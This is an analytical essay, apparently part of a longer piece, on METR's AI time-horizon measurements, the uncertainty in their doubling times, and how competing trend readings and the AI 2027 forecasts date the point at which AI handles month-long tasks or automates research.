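When a task is exactly as long as the model's horizon, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50 percent chance. The exponent β sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. METR then finds the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date.

Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

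### The measurements of 2026

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time for three periods:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

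(METR rounds 196 days up to seven months. The models from before 2023 kept their old scores.)

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though most of the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's score by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

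The uncertainty grows with the horizon:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

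*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains the last row. METR can find a model's upper limit only if the model fails at something, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The human times are also least reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

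In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon plot at roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

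### The date of a one-month task

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times the May 2026 level of 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. The table shows when the trend would reach a working month if the doubling time is seven months or four months. The four-month doubling time is close to METR's figure for models since 2023.

| Threshold | Doublings | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months |
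|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | February 2027 | October 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | spring 2028 | June 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | June 2030 | September 2028 |
| A hundred working months | 10.0 | March 2032 | September 2029 |

In 2025, METR expected AI to reach the one-month task between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. The expected dates are now earlier because the horizon grew faster than the long-run trend. It rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16 hours in a little over 14 months, which is four doublings, or one every 3.6 months. At the long-run rate, the horizon in May 2026 would have been about four hours.

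The last row shows that a hundredfold error adds about 46 months to the wait at the slower rate and 27 at the faster. This is much less than the ten years that the same error adds to a brain forecast with an 18-month doubling time, but it is large relative to the original wait. At the faster rate, a forecaster who expected to wait 13 months has to wait 40.

The starting level is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6's error range, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, which is more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extended the trend to the same thresholds and resampled the list of models 10,000 times. Its error bands show how much the date depends on the choice of models, but leave out the uncertainty in METR's tasks.

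Errors in the human times affect the estimated horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler, a forum writer, allowed for these errors, including those from failed attempts, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size shifts the date a threshold is reached by eight months at the slower doubling rate and five at the faster. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short.

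### Where a hundredfold error could come from

The simplest source is the success rate. An employer may not want a worker who fails half the time, and models succeed more often on shorter tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons at two doublings, or 14 months on the original trend. The gap varies between models. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon falls by a factor of four, from 16 hours at 50 percent to 4 hours at 80 percent. Claude Opus 4.5's falls by a factor of about eleven, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

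METR's curve can be used to estimate how much shorter tasks must be to meet a stricter reliability standard. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Mythos Preview reaches those odds on tasks four times shorter than its 50 percent horizon, so its β is 1. At 99 percent the odds are 99 to 1, so the tasks have to be 99 times shorter, or just under ten minutes. Using the 50 percent horizon when 99 percent reliability is needed therefore overstates the task length about a hundredfold. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, since METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. The standard also matters less when answers are easy to check. If a program can test the answer, an AI that succeeds half the time can try again.

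The measured horizon also depends on the people METR timed. They were seeing each task for the first time, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project can be much faster, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, puts the gap at up to tenfold. The kind of work matters even more. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks people are paid to do.

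Most jobs are also messier than METR's tests. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the test tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. He is right that AI's level of performance on these tasks doesn't carry over to jobs. When METR asked models to design new evaluations in its November tests, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, so Witkin goes too far when he concludes that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers.

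AI companies have begun to publish figures for their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from them that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times higher. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 to 35 months at four to seven months per doubling. The essay accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, but argues that the gap is widening because the length of real tasks AI can do is growing more slowly than the benchmark estimates.

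Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly support this. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to those four numbers gives:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50 percent success | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours | 5 months |
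| Horizon at 80 percent success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | roughly 19 months |

The fit is rough, especially in the second row, which is far below the task lengths OpenAI reported. Some tasks are ambiguous or impossible, which keeps success below 80 percent however good the model is. But if the pattern is real, a forecaster can't correct for messy work by raising the threshold once, because the trend is about as fast as METR's at 50 percent success and several times slower at 80 percent.

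### Rival curves

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. METR uses a steady exponential, which accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

Others use only recent models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, puts current growth at tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold on the old trend. Its author expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and they can't keep up that pace once it takes a large share of their budgets.

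Part of the apparent acceleration could come from how the time horizon is measured. A statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found a kink in the relation between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for AI, at tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling the horizon may therefore take more progress in one part of the range than in another.

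A third group expects growth to be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. They argue that someone who can do a one-month project needs few new skills to do a two-month one, whereas going from one minute to two may require several. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 131 days starting in May 2026, the horizon would become infinite in December 2029. That date doesn't depend on the current horizon or the threshold, so an error in either hardly matters as long as the curve is right.

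At the other extreme, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data up to November 2025. Growth on this curve was fastest on 6 June 2025 and has slowed since. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, largely determined the fit. METR measures errors on a logarithmic scale, which gives GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the two fits hard to compare, and they offer theirs as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

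Later models have already passed the curve's ceiling. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. This one is steepest in June 2025, and the best models before and after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling is near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the data, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks. The low end of the error range for Claude Opus 4.6 is five hours.

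Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for reasoning, the training that teaches models to work through a problem before answering. The first curve bends in November 2024 and the second in June 2026, so the combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's November results count against it, since growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. Ge and colleagues allow that a new breakthrough could keep growth going, but a forecaster would then have to predict breakthroughs, which the curve doesn't help with.

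The table applies each reading to the same starting point, 16 hours in May 2026:

| Reading of the trend | One-month task | Cost of a hundredfold error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady since 2019, doubling every 196 days | March 2028 | 43 months |
| Since 2023, every 131 days | July 2027 | 29 months |
| Since 2024, every 89 days | March 2027 | 19 months |
| First doubling 131 days, each 10 percent shorter | June 2027 | 15 months |
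| Simple S-curve, ceiling near 200 minutes | never | does not apply |

### If computing grows more slowly

The horizon has grown alongside spending on computing, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen if that spending slowed. In its model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve because companies invest in computing. Since both the horizon and computing grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in computing.

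If computing then grows half as fast, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. The one-month task takes 47 months instead of 24, and a hundredfold error delays the date by almost eight years. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing, Whitfill and colleagues found that AI would reach one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend predicts.

METR's analysis of Anthropic, however, suggests that AI progress can speed up without extra computing, at least for a year at one company. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause, and that it attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration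 to the use of AI in research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano dispute this and find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The public can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has done the most to turn time horizons into forecast dates. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI automating programming and then AI research during 2027. The forecast behind it extended METR's trend to a horizon long enough for a superhuman programmer, and gave much of the weight to a faster-than-exponential curve.

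In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) objected to the forecast at length. *The practical value of flawed models* explains that much of the criticism concerned that curve. titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical justification or fit past data well before anyone based decisions on it. The group replied that its model was the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see and correct the reasoning. The group also released a new version that fixed some of the problems.

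*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. A closer match would not have settled which curve to use. But titotal is right that a curve needs strong independent support if its shape almost entirely determines the date on which it reaches infinity.

When the group later graded its scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. By January 2026, Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had pushed back his forecast for the milestones to around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029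 to mid-2028.

By August the group had doubts about the threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, which is still a doubling-time forecast but uses a different quantity and threshold.

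METR's report on Anthropic moved the dates again. From it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They then estimated when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI:

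| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of their earlier model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on data from Anthropic. METR considered Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up very weak evidence. It also warned that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, METR cautioned, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

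### Compared with the brain forecasts

A time horizon is a better quantity to extrapolate than operations per second because it measures something AI can do. Blue Gene/L reached Bostrom's lower threshold without any breakthrough in AI, but a model has to complete long tasks to reach a 16-hour horizon.

Forecasts of the horizon can also be checked quickly, whereas Moravec's forecasts took decades to check. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reconsiders a prediction of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours, after a 12-hour result in February. By November Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was estimating 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, based on Anthropic's capability index. In *AI 2027*'s fast scenario, AI was doing tasks of several months by then. Within twenty months, the original seven-month trend had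 turned out too slow and the scenario too fast.

But the horizon is harder to measure than computing speed. Anyone can count a chip's operations, but METR has to keep inventing longer tasks and finding people to spend days or weeks on them. Companies also compete for high scores, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes. Competition helped keep Moore's law on schedule and may do the same for the horizon, but it also rewards training on the kind of task METR can score.

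The threshold remains a guess. Forecasters chose 167 hours because it is a working month, and there is no particular reason for a job, a company or a field of research to change when AI reaches that horizon. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do a day of an experienced employee's work, since most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score.
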